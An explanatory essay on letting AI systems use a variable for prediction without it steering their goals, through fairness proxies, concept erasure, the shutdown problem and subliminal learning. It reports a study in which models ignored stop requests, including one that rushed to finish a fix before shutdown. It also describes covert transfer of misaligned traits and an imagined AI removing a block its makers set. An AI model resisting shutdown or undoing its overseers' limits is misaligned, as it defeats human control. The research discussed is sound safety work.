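# Can an AI use information to predict without letting it steer its goals?

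## What it means to know something and not be steered by it

The designer of an AI system that makes decisions sometimes wants it to use a particular fact or quantity to make predictions without letting that information shape what the system pursues. This aim comes up in fairness research, recommender system design and AI safety, usually under different names. We call the fact or quantity the restricted variable, or X.

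Suppose a lender uses a model to decide who gets a loan. The model has access to each applicant's demographic group, perhaps because the lender audits its decisions by group. Group membership predicts repayment, but the lender does not want it to determine who gets a loan. Here X is the applicant's group.

A recommender system picks posts for a user and is rewarded for clicks. To pick well, it has to model the user's opinions, which are X in this example. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) write that the designers of such a system would like it to show posts that fit each user's interests, without using polarising content to make the user click more predictably.

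Another example is a software agent that, partway through a long task, can predict from the messages it reads when its operators will switch it off. The operators don't mind that it can predict this, but they would object if it acted to delay the shutdown. Here, X is whether and when someone switches the agent off.

All three designers might say that they want to "keep X out of the goals". They would mean different things by it.

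### Beliefs, utilities and what "steer" means

Decision theory describes an agent by its beliefs and its utilities. The beliefs are probabilities, one for each way the world might be, and the utilities are numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome. The agent calculates an option's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. It then takes the option with the highest expected utility, a rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats as orthodox.

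On this picture, beliefs exist to guide choices. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929 that a belief is a "map by which we steer". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) traces the thought to C. S. Peirce, who held that beliefs guide our actions. A designer who asks for a belief that does not steer is therefore asking for something at odds with what beliefs ordinarily do, so the request needs to be stated carefully.

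The lender's utility is money and doesn't include the applicant's group, so taken literally, the rule "keep X out of the goals" is already met. But a profit-maximizing lender that believes one group repays less often will refuse that group. X still affects the decision through the lender's beliefs, so the literal reading protects nobody. The opposite reading, that X may not affect anything the system does, is too strict, because a recommender that ignored opinions would have little basis for its recommendations.

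The designers care about whether X steers the system, meaning whether X affects which outcomes the system selects its outputs to bring about. This can happen because X informs the choice, because the system gains by changing X, or because training favoured outputs for their effect on X.

A designer also cannot simply inspect a trained system to see whether X is on its list of goals. The overview *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* explains that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain constraints, the agent "can be represented as" having numerical beliefs and desires. This result gives us a way to describe the agent's choices, but it does not identify a part of a neural network that holds the utilities. The definitions below therefore rely on information, behaviour, incentives and training rather than on finding a stored goal.

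### Causal graphs with a decision in them

A causal graph draws variables as nodes and direct causal influence as arrows. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) borrows a textbook example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm influences whether the security company calls. An intervention fixes a node's value from outside, overriding its usual causes, and affects only what lies forward along the arrows. Setting off the alarm by hand therefore makes the call more likely but doesn't change the chance of a burglary. Hearing the alarm should raise our estimate of that chance, because the sound is evidence of a burglar. Much of the subject depends on this distinction between learning a variable's value and setting it.

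A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with two special kinds of node. A decision node marks the agent's choice, and a utility node marks what the agent tries to maximize. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means the agent observes the variable at the other end before it chooses. A policy is a rule that turns observations into decisions, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on expected utility. The diagram does not specify a policy, so one can draw the same situation with and without a given information link and compare the highest expected utility that any policy could achieve in each.

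The diagram of the recommender represents the user's opinions as two nodes, one before the system chooses posts and one after. The original opinions feed a model of those opinions, which has an information link to the choice of posts. The posts affect the user's later opinions, and the posts and later opinions together produce the clicks. The designers are happy for the system to use information about the original opinions, but they want it to have no incentive to influence the later ones.

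### Four separations

**Exclusion** means that the system has no information about X at all. Cutting the information link from X to the decision does not achieve this if the remaining observations carry information about X, as some usually do in realistic data.

**Non-response** means that the system may know X, but its decisions would be the same if X were different. To test for it, we change X, follow the effects through the causal graph, and see whether the decision changes. Everitt and colleagues say that a policy responds to X if at least one intervention on X changes the decision in at least one set of background circumstances.

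Non-response is easy to confuse with exclusion, but it can hold when exclusion fails. Suppose a recommender sees only a user's age, and age correlates with political opinion. Exclusion fails because the system can guess her opinion fairly well. Non-response still holds because if she had come to a different opinion, her age would be the same, and the recommender would show her the same posts.

**Non-control** means that the system may respond to X but has no incentive to change it. The system can still change X as a side effect of something else it does, as long as it gains nothing from the change.

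*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which someone has reason to respond to something she can't control, and to control something she can't respond to. A lecturer who wants good test results has to decide whether to put a lecture online. She has reason to respond to the number of graduate students in the class, though her decision can't change it. She would like to control attendance, but she can't respond to it because it comes after the decision. She has also read the reviews of a recent paper of hers, but she has no reason to respond to them or try to change them when she makes this decision. So it is possible to know something without being steered by it. This is easy when the information is irrelevant to the decision, but the designers have a harder problem because X is relevant.

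**Consequence invariance** means that nothing in training selects forecasts for the effects they have once released. The term comes from *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the safety case for the "Scientist AI" of the research organisation LawZero. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Its developers may not reward it for what its forecasts bring about, or choose between saved versions of it based on their prediction error after deployment. If the effects of a forecast become known, developers can add them to the dataset for a later training run as ordinary observations.

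Under consequence invariance, a predictor can still forecast the effects of its own outputs. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes an earlier, related idea, "consequence-blindness", in which a predictor would ignore the influence of its predictions altogether, though the paper acknowledges that the concept is somewhat nebulous. Consequence invariance is easier to state because it restricts the training process. For the same reason, it does not directly constrain what the trained system will do, and Bengio and colleagues need further assumptions to draw conclusions about the system's behavior.

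The lender wants non-response. It may settle for exclusion as a way to get it, though a lender that audits its decisions by group needs the group information somewhere. Non-control doesn't help, because no loan decision changes an applicant's group, so even the most discriminatory lender would satisfy it. Consequence invariance doesn't help much either. A model that learns from a fixed file of old loans can satisfy it fully and still mark down every member of a group. Conversely, a model that has never had any information about group, but that the lender keeps adjusting in response to live profits, violates consequence invariance even though it satisfies exclusion.

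The recommender's designers want it to respond to a user's earlier opinions without controlling the later ones. They worry that showing posts that provoke strong emotion could raise the click rate, because, as Everitt and colleagues suggest, a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

The off switch is the most complicated of the three. An agent that behaves the same whether or not someone has pressed the switch can't be turned off, which would be disastrous. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports a formulation by the philosopher Elliott Thornley with three demands: the agent shuts down when someone presses the switch, it does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise it pursues its goals competently. The first demand requires the agent to respond to the switch, and the second requires it not to try to control whether the switch is pressed.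 Thorstad drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. The second demand is needed because, as *Human Control* (2023) notes, shutdown deprives an agent trained on long-term reward of any reward still to come.

An agent can be built to ignore the forecast of a shutdown, as opposed to the press of the switch itself. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists an approach called "ignorance", in which the agent behaves as if the shutdown were certain not to happen. This removes its reason to resist being switched off, but presumably it also would not save its work before a scheduled shutdown, which most operators would probably want it to do.

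In current models, responding to a shutdown and resisting one can be hard to tell apart. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded coding sessions and found that seven models, taken together, failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. One model, Kimi K3, was ordered to stop because it had nearly used up its budget for processing text, and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The model disobeyed the order, but it did so by treating the coming shutdown as a deadline and hurrying, without trying to control the shutdown itself.

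Consequence invariance suits a designer whose product is the forecast. Suppose the operators read forecasts from a separate system that predicts whether they will need to switch the agent off this week. A reassuring forecast could make them relax, which would help keep the agent running. The forecaster's designer wants it to take that effect into account if accuracy requires it. She also wants a training process that never scores a forecast higher because it had that effect.

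### What it costs to ignore X

Ignoring a useful variable makes decisions worse, and in simple cases one can calculate by how much. Suppose half the lender's applicants have X = 1 and repay with probability 0.9, while the rest have X = 0 and repay with probability 0.5. The lender earns 1 when a loan is repaid, loses 2 when a borrower defaults, and earns nothing when it refuses a loan. It knows nothing else that distinguishes the applicants.

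A loan to an applicant with X = 1 then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.70 on average. A loan to an applicant with X = 0 earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.50. A lender that ignores X has to treat all applicants alike, so its best option is to lend to everyone, which earns 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × (−0.50) = 0.10 per applicant. A lender that uses X lends only where X = 1 and earns 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35 per applicant. Ignoring X therefore costs 0.25 per applicant. The lender that uses X earns this extra 0.25 by refusing everyone with X = 0, including the half who would have repaid.

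That difference is the value of information, meaning how much more the best policy earns when it can observe X before deciding. Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *What You Earn from What You Learn* with a used car that is equally likely to be good or a lemon. An inspection lets the buyer accept the good car and decline the lemon, instead of making the same choice in both cases. They measure the value as a ratio, the largest factor by which the information could multiply the payoff when payoffs are never negative. For the car, that factor is 2. The difference is a better measure for the lender, who can lose money, because adding the same amount to every outcome would change a ratio but not the difference of 0.25.

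X can predict well and still be useless to a decision-maker. Suppose the applicants with X = 0 repaid with probability 0.7. The lender breaks even at two-thirds, so the best policy is now to lend to everyone, and the lender loses nothing by ignoring X. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts has less room to ignore it. If the system is scored by squared error on these same applicants, a single forecast of 0.8 for everybody has an expected error of 0.16, while separate forecasts of 0.9 and 0.7 reduce that to 0.15. The system's forecast is its decision, so ignoring X lowers its expected reward whenever X would have changed the forecast.

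The value also depends on what the system already observes. Everitt and colleagues give the example in a 2019 paper of a fitness app that recommends how much to eat. The user's step count is useful to the app, but an estimate of walking distance computed from that count adds nothing, because it contains no new information. Similarly, if the rest of a loan application already contained everything X could reveal about repayment, the lender would lose nothing by deleting X, and the deletion would probably do little to protect applicants.

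In the original example, the 0.25 is real money, and optimization pushes to recover it. Training that scores lending policies by profit moves towards any policy that earns more than 0.10, whether it reads X off the application form or reconstructs X from the other answers.

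## Leaving a variable out, and how it returns through proxies

The most direct way to keep X from steering a decision is to delete it. The lender drops the column for demographic group, trains its model on the remaining columns and stops asking applicants for their group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls this "fairness through unawareness". An outsider can confirm that the column is gone, and two applicants who differ only in group get the same answer. Deleting the column also fits the anti-classification principle in American discrimination law, which *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023) describes as the principle that institutions should not make decisions based on race.

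Unawareness is an attempt to exclude a variable X by deleting its column from the data, but it often fails because the remaining columns carry information about X. A feature that carries such information is called a proxy. When many features each carry part of the information about X, so that deleting X does not remove it, computer scientists call this a redundant encoding.

### How the objection developed

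Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, studied classification rules, which are if-then statements that a program extracts from past decisions. They showed that removing every discriminatory attribute is not enough to prevent discrimination when someone can combine the rules with background knowledge. For example, a rule that refuses applicants from a certain district does not mention race. But if census figures show that nearly all the district's residents belong to one racial group, the rule has much the same effect as one that names the group, and using such a rule deliberately is called redlining.

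In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) extended the worry from a single telltale feature to years of online activity, in which group membership may be "embedded holographically". They argued that deleting the Facebook fields for a user's sex and for whom he is interested in would almost surely not hide that he is gay, and pointed to an informal study that predicted whether men were gay from the sexual preferences of their male friends. Such an encoding can do harm even if nobody notices it. They proposed instead a public measure of how different two people are for the task at hand. The classifier's outcome probabilities for two people may then differ by no more than that measure. Dwork and colleagues counted producing the measure among the most challenging parts of their framework.

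In 2016, Hardt and colleagues dismissed unawareness as ineffective in a single sentence and proposed equalized odds, which requires the prediction to be independent of group among people with the same true outcome. For the lender, this means that applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to, and the same holds among applicants who would default. Their method adjusts the output of a finished model using the applicant's group as an input, so the lender would have to know X when making the decision.

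Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, brought the problem into American employment law. They explained to the federal employment regulator that data-driven decisions can discriminate without anyone intending it. It is hard to know which proxies to delete as well, because accurate decisions often depend on factors that correlate with protected traits. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, notes that there is no obvious way to tell how strong the correlation must be to become worrisome.

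### What a proxy earns

The lender earns 0.10 per applicant when it ignores X and 0.35 when it uses X. Suppose it deletes X but keeps the applicant's district. There are two districts, and district matches X for 80 percent of the applicants in each group. District has no other connection with repayment.

In the first district, 80 percent of applicants have X = 1, so a loan earns 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × (−0.50) = 0.46 on average. In the second, a loan earns 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × (−0.50) = −0.26. The best policy is to lend only in the first district, where half the applicants live, which earns 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.23 per applicant. The lender has recovered 0.13 of the 0.25 it gave up. It now refuses 80 percent of applicants with X = 0 and 20 percent of those with X = 1. This can happen even if nobody at the lender is prejudiced or knows that district and group are related.

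The lender can also combine many weak proxies. A feature that matches X only 60 percent of the time adds little alone, raising earnings per applicant from 0.10 to 0.11. But if the application has 25 such features with independent errors, a majority vote among them gives the correct value of X about 85 percent of the time, and lending based on that vote earns about 0.26. With 101 features, the vote is right about 98 percent of the time and earns about 0.34, nearly as much as using X itself.

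This calculation depends heavily on the features being independent. If the 25 features were copies of one another, the majority would be right only 60 percent of the time, and real features overlap a good deal. Cheng and colleagues tested how much this matters on the health records of about 5.2 million American patients who had reported their race. They began with names and addresses, which are standard inputs for statistical estimates of race, and added over 1,000 other features, including insurance plans, allergies, vital signs, diagnoses and procedures. The added features supplied little more information about race, and the estimates remained noisy. This is evidence against a simple version of the worry in Prince and Schwarcz (2020), who link the growth of proxy discrimination to smarter AI and bigger data.

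It is less reassuring for a lender, whose forms normally include a name and address. Images and free text may also reveal more about the omitted variable than columns of diagnoses do. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which models identified patients' self-reported race from X-rays with scores between 0.91 and 0.99. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In another study they cite, models told Black from White patients by their clinical notes with a score as high as 0.83, while more than 40 physicians could not do so from the same notes. A third study found that models could predict age and sex from heart ultrasounds but could not reliably predict race. How much of the omitted variable can be recovered has to be measured for each kind of data, because human intuition is a poor guide. In mortgage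 data from Boston, the ordinary inputs to credit pricing predicted race better than ZIP code, the proxy people usually suspect.

### How a feature picks up weight from a missing one

The district in the lending example stood in for X completely. More often, a feature has some legitimate use and also partly stands in for X, as a linear regression shows. Linear regression chooses the weights that bring a weighted sum of the features as close as possible to the outcome. Suppose the outcome is exactly S + 2X, where S is the applicant's savings. The lender also records Z, which equals X plus random noise with the same variance as X. S is independent of both X and Z. Given all three features, the regression finds weights of 1 for S, 2 for X and 0 for Z, because Z has no effect of its own.

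If the lender now deletes X, S keeps its weight of 1 because it is independent of everything else. The rest of the outcome is 2X, and only Z carries any information about it. The best weight for Z is the covariance of 2X with Z, divided by the variance of Z. If X has variance v, the covariance is 2v and the variance of Z is v + v = 2v, so Z gets a weight of 1. Applicants now gain or lose because of Z, which has no effect on the outcome but is correlated with X.

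Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes several papers that treat proxies this way, and quotes an insurance example in which membership of a certain Facebook group predicts claims, but would probably stop predicting them if the model controlled for applicants' genetic predisposition to cancer. This suggests testing whether a feature is a proxy for X by adding X to the model and checking whether the feature's weight falls sharply.

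The weights in this test don't always show which feature is closer to the outcome. Suppose one feature fully determines a second, and the second fully determines the outcome. Both predict equally well, and a regression that includes only one of them gives it all the weight. If both are included, a common method that favors short lists of features may give either one a weight of zero. Hardt and colleagues prove a broader result. Two situations can differ in what causes what, and in what people would intuitively think fair, even though the statistics relating group, prediction and outcome are identical. No test that uses only those statistics can tell the two situations apart, so deciding that Z is only a stand-in requires some causal knowledge about Z.

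### Using X in order to keep it out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a remedy that follows from the regression example. The lender first fits the model with X included, so that Z gets none of the weight that belongs to X. To make predictions, the lender then gives every applicant the same value of X, the population average. The prediction becomes S plus a constant, and Z no longer affects it.

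If Z did matter in its own right, so that the outcome was S + 2X + Z, a model without X would give Z a weight of 2. Pope and Sydnor's method gives it the correct weight of 1. Deleting Z along with X would also remove the proxy effect, but the model would then miss Z's own effect on the outcome.

Modern models do more than add up weighted features, so Tenev (2024) adapts the method for them in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*. The adapted method predicts each applicant's outcome once for every group the applicant might belong to, then averages the predictions, weighted by each group's share of the population. In the lending example, the two predictions are repayment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, so everyone gets 0.7. Because this is above the break-even point of two-thirds, the lender lends to everyone. It earns 0.10 again and loses the 0.13 it had recovered by using the district.

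Tenev, an economist at a US bank regulator, tested the method on about 2 million mortgage applications from 2018. He switched approvals to denials at random for Hispanic and Latino applicants until their denial rate had roughly doubled. He then trained models on the altered decisions to see whether they would reproduce a bias of known size. The table gives denial rates in percent.

| | Hispanic or Latino | Other applicants |
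|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 9.5 | 6.2 |
| Decisions with the added bias | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Model trained without ethnicity | 17.3 | 6.4 |
| Pope and Sydnor's averaging | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Training with a penalty for unequal outcomes | 10.9 | 6.9 |

Leaving ethnicity out removed very little of the bias, even though the model had only standard inputs such as credit score, income, debt, property value and county. Averaging removed more than half of the bias. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the design, since Tenev made every model deny about as many people overall as the biased data did. The penalty brought the two groups closest together, but partly by predicting worse, and it was the worst method at identifying the applications that lenders had originally denied.

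Averaging over ethnicity works when the biased officers used ethnicity itself. Tenev ran a second test in which the added denials fell on the neighborhoods with the largest Hispanic and Latino populations. A model without ethnicity still reproduced this bias, even though its data included only the county, not the neighborhood. The averaging method did well when Tenev averaged over county as well as ethnicity. To do that in practice, a modeler has to guess which proxy past decision-makers used and lose the legitimate predictive value of county.

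Pope and Sydnor's remedy also requires the lender to know X. Cheng and colleagues note that many consumer lenders do not collect data on race, and that federal rules forbid some of them from doing so. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone describes the resulting paradox, in which a decision-maker must ignore group membership to avoid treating people differently by group but must consider it to avoid unequal effects. Cofone proposes altering the training data before a model learns from it.

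A lender without X can guess it from names and addresses, but using guesses makes an audit less accurate. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows this for insurance premiums, where guessed labels mix the effects of the true groups. In the lending example, suppose the lender refuses everyone with X = 0 and nobody else, and an auditor guesses X with 80 percent accuracy. The auditor finds refusal rates of 80 percent for those guessed to have X = 0 and 20 percent for the rest, and so reports a gap of 60 points when the true gap is 100.

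### Remedies that are blind only at the end

Pope and Sydnor's method removes the extra weight on proxies and leaves any remaining difference between groups in place. Other methods are designed to equalize the groups' success rates. They use X during training, as a constraint or a penalty, but the resulting model does not take X as an input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017) that leaving X out of the inputs in this way achieves little and can make things worse.

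Suppose first that the other features determine X completely. Any rule that uses X can then be rewritten to compute X from those features instead of reading it directly. Both rules make the same decisions, so there is no reason for the law to treat the rewritten one more leniently.

If the features only partly reveal X, the method favors people who resemble the disadvantaged group. Lipton and colleagues built an artificial hiring record in which employers had looked only at work experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women tended to have longer hair. A blind method trained to equalize hiring rates did so by rewarding long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and hired some less experienced men because theirs was long. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives a more realistic example,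 in which such a method favors applicants in the subfields of computer science that more women have historically chosen. The method then favors a man who works on human-computer interaction over a woman who works on machine learning.

Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern, on a smaller scale, in the records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's program. To simulate past bias, they first changed a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The other features predicted gender only weakly, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The blind method turned 43 admissions into rejections, and 5 of the 43 were women whose other features were typical of men.

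They prefer to use X openly, by setting a separate cutoff for each group. Once someone has decided what share of each group to admit, the most accurate policy is to admit those with the highest predicted success within each group. Any other policy with the same shares would admit a weaker candidate over a stronger one from the same group. On the admissions data, at equal accuracy, women's admission rate reached 78.3 percent of men's with separate cutoffs, slightly above the 77.6 percent reached with the blind method. But the blind method could not narrow the gap further, while separate cutoffs could make the rates almost equal while losing less than one percent in accuracy.

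Separate cutoffs also keep the forecast apart from the decision. The model estimates each applicant's chance of success as accurately as it can, with X included, and the institution states openly how it will act on the estimates. Blind methods distort the estimates, which makes their meaning unclear. However, separate cutoffs make X steer the decision by design, and Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that the legality of this is disputed. Separate cutoffs work well for a designer who wants equal outcomes, but they don't help one who wants the decision to be unaffected by X or to meet a causal standard such as counterfactual fairness.

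### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A person who looked for a district or a turn of phrase in a clinical note could find it. Language models can also pick up information from data in which a reader would find nothing. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) credits this discovery to Cloud and colleagues, who reported it in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

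The experiment uses two models, a teacher and a student. Researchers give the teacher a standing instruction to love a certain animal, such as cats, and have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, then train the student on the rest without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes answers cats. The preference transfers most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same original model.

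Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, measured how robust subliminal learning is, using 10,000 number sequences for each training set. In one series, 8.9 percent of a small open model's answers named wolves before training, and up to 50.4 percent did afterwards. The rate fell to 12.9 percent when the researchers removed the model's usual opening instruction, which it had seen throughout training. The effect also depended on the training method. LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest with medium-sized additions and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unstable channel for passing on behavior.

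Calling the effect an artifact may be too dismissive, because LoRA is widely used and the effect appears often. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's training service, whose methods OpenAI does not disclose. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in all eight new tasks tested. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that traits pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text under strict content controls, even when the text's meaning opposes the trait. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained a student on number sequences and then used it as the text-reading part of an image generator, which drew the student's favored animal more often.

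The effect comes partly from the few places where teacher and student would have chosen different digits, an explanation Nief and colleagues take from earlier work. Hiding those digits from the student during training eliminates the effect. The numbers therefore contain information about the teacher's trait, but in a form that a similar model absorbs and a human reader or keyword filter misses. Checks that examine the model work better. Amjith and colleagues can identify the trait of nearly every student from its weights alone, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* describes a method that detects and prevents the transfer without harming task performance.

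This is close to the worst case for a designer who wants a system to know X without being steered by it. The student never learns that its teacher loves wolves, so it gains no useful knowledge, yet its own preferences shift. Most of these experiments involve harmless preferences for particular animals, though Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misaligned behavior.

### Excluding a subject from a general predictor

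Unlike a lender's model, a more general system predicts many things, and its designer may want it to leave one subject alone. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) gives that name to a limit that makes an AI not model some part of reality, or model it only crudely. One reason for such a limit is safety, since an AI that does not model its programmers' minds in detail is less able to manipulate them.

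Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, asks how anyone would build an AI that predicts everything else in the world well but does not know what is in your basement. This is difficult because facts are connected. The contents of the basement affect the electricity bill, the smell on the stairs and what you buy next week. An AI trained to predict all of these would gain accuracy from some internal quantity that rises when there is a freezer downstairs. That quantity would function as a model of the basement even if nobody labeled it as one. The same problem arose with the 25 proxies, except that this system builds the proxy itself, from evidence that nobody thought to remove.

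His second example is a good mathematician that never knows or cares whether 333 is a prime number. The digits of 333 add up to 9, which shows that it is divisible by 9. Multiplying 3 by 111 also shows that it is not prime. To keep the mathematician ignorant, one would have to forbid the digit check for this number and somehow interfere with ordinary multiplication. Mathematical implications have no noise, so anything that implies the excluded fact reveals it completely.

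An AI's own reasoning can also undo an exclusion. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes an imagined AI whose makers have blocked it from thinking about distant superintelligences, so that none can influence it. The AI notices the block, suspects that a hostile superintelligence put it there, and removes the block for its makers' sake. This is a single invented scenario, and the post acknowledges obvious objections to generalizing from it. Still, it illustrates how a capable system may have its own reasons to restore excluded information, a problem that a lender never has with a deleted column.

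Yudkowsky concedes that most practical reasons for an exclusion would be satisfied by one that is good enough, without perfect ignorance of one subject and perfect accuracy on all others. The lending example supports him. A proxy changes the lender's policy only if loans to the people it marks as X = 0 lose money on average, which requires it to be right more than about 58 percent of the time. Below that, the best policy is to lend to everyone, just as if the lender knew nothing about X. A forecaster scored by squared error on the same applicants has no such threshold. Even a proxy that is right only 55 percent of the time reduces the error, because forecasts of 0.72 and 0.68 do better than 0.70 for everyone. The gain is 0.0004 on an error of 0.21, so a designer who knew which feature was the proxy could remove the incentive with even a small penalty for using it.

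## Erasing a variable from a trained model

If a network learns a proxy for X during training, the designer can still try to remove the proxy afterwards. Doing so requires some account of what it means for a network to contain X.

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called a vector, and each of its layers computes a new vector from the last. BERT, an early language model from Google, uses 768 numbers for each word. In the loose sense common in this research, a network represents X if someone can work out X from one of these vectors. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small model they train to predict X from the vectors. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If it predicts X well on new examples, the vectors contain information about X that a weighted sum can extract.

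### Readable is not the same as used

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses X. A vector that describes a loan application in detail will contain a lot of information that never affects the decision. To find out whether the network uses X, one has to remove X and see whether the network's behavior changes.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues erased several grammatical properties from BERT's vectors. For each property, they trained a linear probe, deleted the directions (weighted sums of a vector's numbers) that the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe beat guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited vectors to the layer that predicts words, which had been right about 94 percent of the time before the edit. The table gives percentages.

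| Property | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after deleting as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |

Elazar and colleagues studied six properties and found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it affected the model's word predictions. For example, a probe could find the start of a phrase 85 percent of the time, against 59 percent for guessing, yet removing that information did not make the model worse at predicting words.

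The last column is a control for the damage that any large deletion does. Removing fine-grained part of speech deleted 585 directions, and deleting 585 random ones also hurt performance badly, so only part of the drop is due to the missing grammar. A null result applies only to the part of the network after the edit. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in its earlier layers, even if removing them at the last layer has no effect.

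### How linear erasure works

Deleting hundreds of directions is a crude way to remove one variable. *LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", shows that a linear eraser works if and only if it makes the average vector the same in every group, and gives the smallest edit that does this. For the lender, the average over applicants with X = 1 must equal the average over applicants with X = 0. Equivalently, every number in the vector must have zero covariance with X.

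When the two groups have the same average vector, no linear reader can recover X. A linear reader's average output over a group equals its output on the group's average vector, so its average output is the same for both groups. Suppose we score the reader with a convex penalty, such as squared error or the logarithmic penalty used to train most classifiers. If we replace its outputs in each group with the group's average output, the average penalty never increases. Since that average output is the same for both groups, the reader does no better than a constant that ignores the vector. Conversely, if the average vectors differ, some linear reader beats every constant.

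To meet this condition, LEACE first transforms the vectors so that all directions have equal variance and none are correlated with each other. It then removes the part that covaries with X, which is a single direction when there are two groups. Finally, it undoes the first transformation.

A small example from the paper shows what the first and last steps achieve. X is either 1 or −1, and the vector has two numbers. The first is also 1 or −1, chosen at random and unrelated to X, and the second is the first plus X. Setting the second number to zero would erase X, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces the second number with a copy of the first. This erases X just as completely, with a mean squared change of 1, because it keeps the part of the second number that didn't come from X.

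*LEACE* also reports a test on short biographies, in which a linear classifier predicts each person's profession from BERT's vectors and X is gender. The test measures bias as the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognizes their true profession, combined across professions. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. Refitting the classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1 percent but widened the gap to 0.158, which undid about two-thirds of the improvement.

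One likely reason is that LEACE equalizes averages over all men and all women, while the gap compares men and women within a profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a hospital that shares vectors of chest X-rays. Recipients may use them to diagnose a collapsed lung but should not learn which patients have a chest tube. Patients with tubes more often have collapsed lungs, so any signal for the diagnosis makes the average vectors of patients with and without tubes differ. To equalize the averages, an eraser must either remove the diagnostic signal or leave an offsetting difference among patients with the same diagnosis. The paper proves that this is true of every edit when X and the task are associated. After applying LEACE, the researchers could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. Their variant equalizes the averages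 within each diagnosis and recovers most of the diagnostic performance lost to LEACE, but recipients can still use the diagnosis to infer how likely a patient is to have a tube.

### What a linear eraser misses

Suppose a vector contains two numbers, a and b, each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. X is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match (exclusive-or). The points with X = 1, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), average to (0, 0), as do the points with X = 0, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Because the two averages are already equal, LEACE changes nothing. A linear probe trained in the usual way gives a 50 percent probability that X = 1 for every point, but multiplying a by b recovers X without error.

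The guarantee concerns average penalties, and a linear rule can sometimes beat it when scored by the number of right answers. For example, a straight line that cuts off the corner (1, 1) classifies three of the four points correctly.

A later classifier can unintentionally recover X from such data. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) considers a classifier with four labels, one for each corner. It computes a linear score for each label and picks the highest, which is not a linear operation. The chosen label then reveals X completely. A lender that sorted applicants into four loan products could recover X this way. The paper also proves that a linear classifier with only two labels cannot leak X, but the proof assumes a stricter condition than equal averages. The four corners don't meet that condition, since the line above already predicts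 X better than chance.

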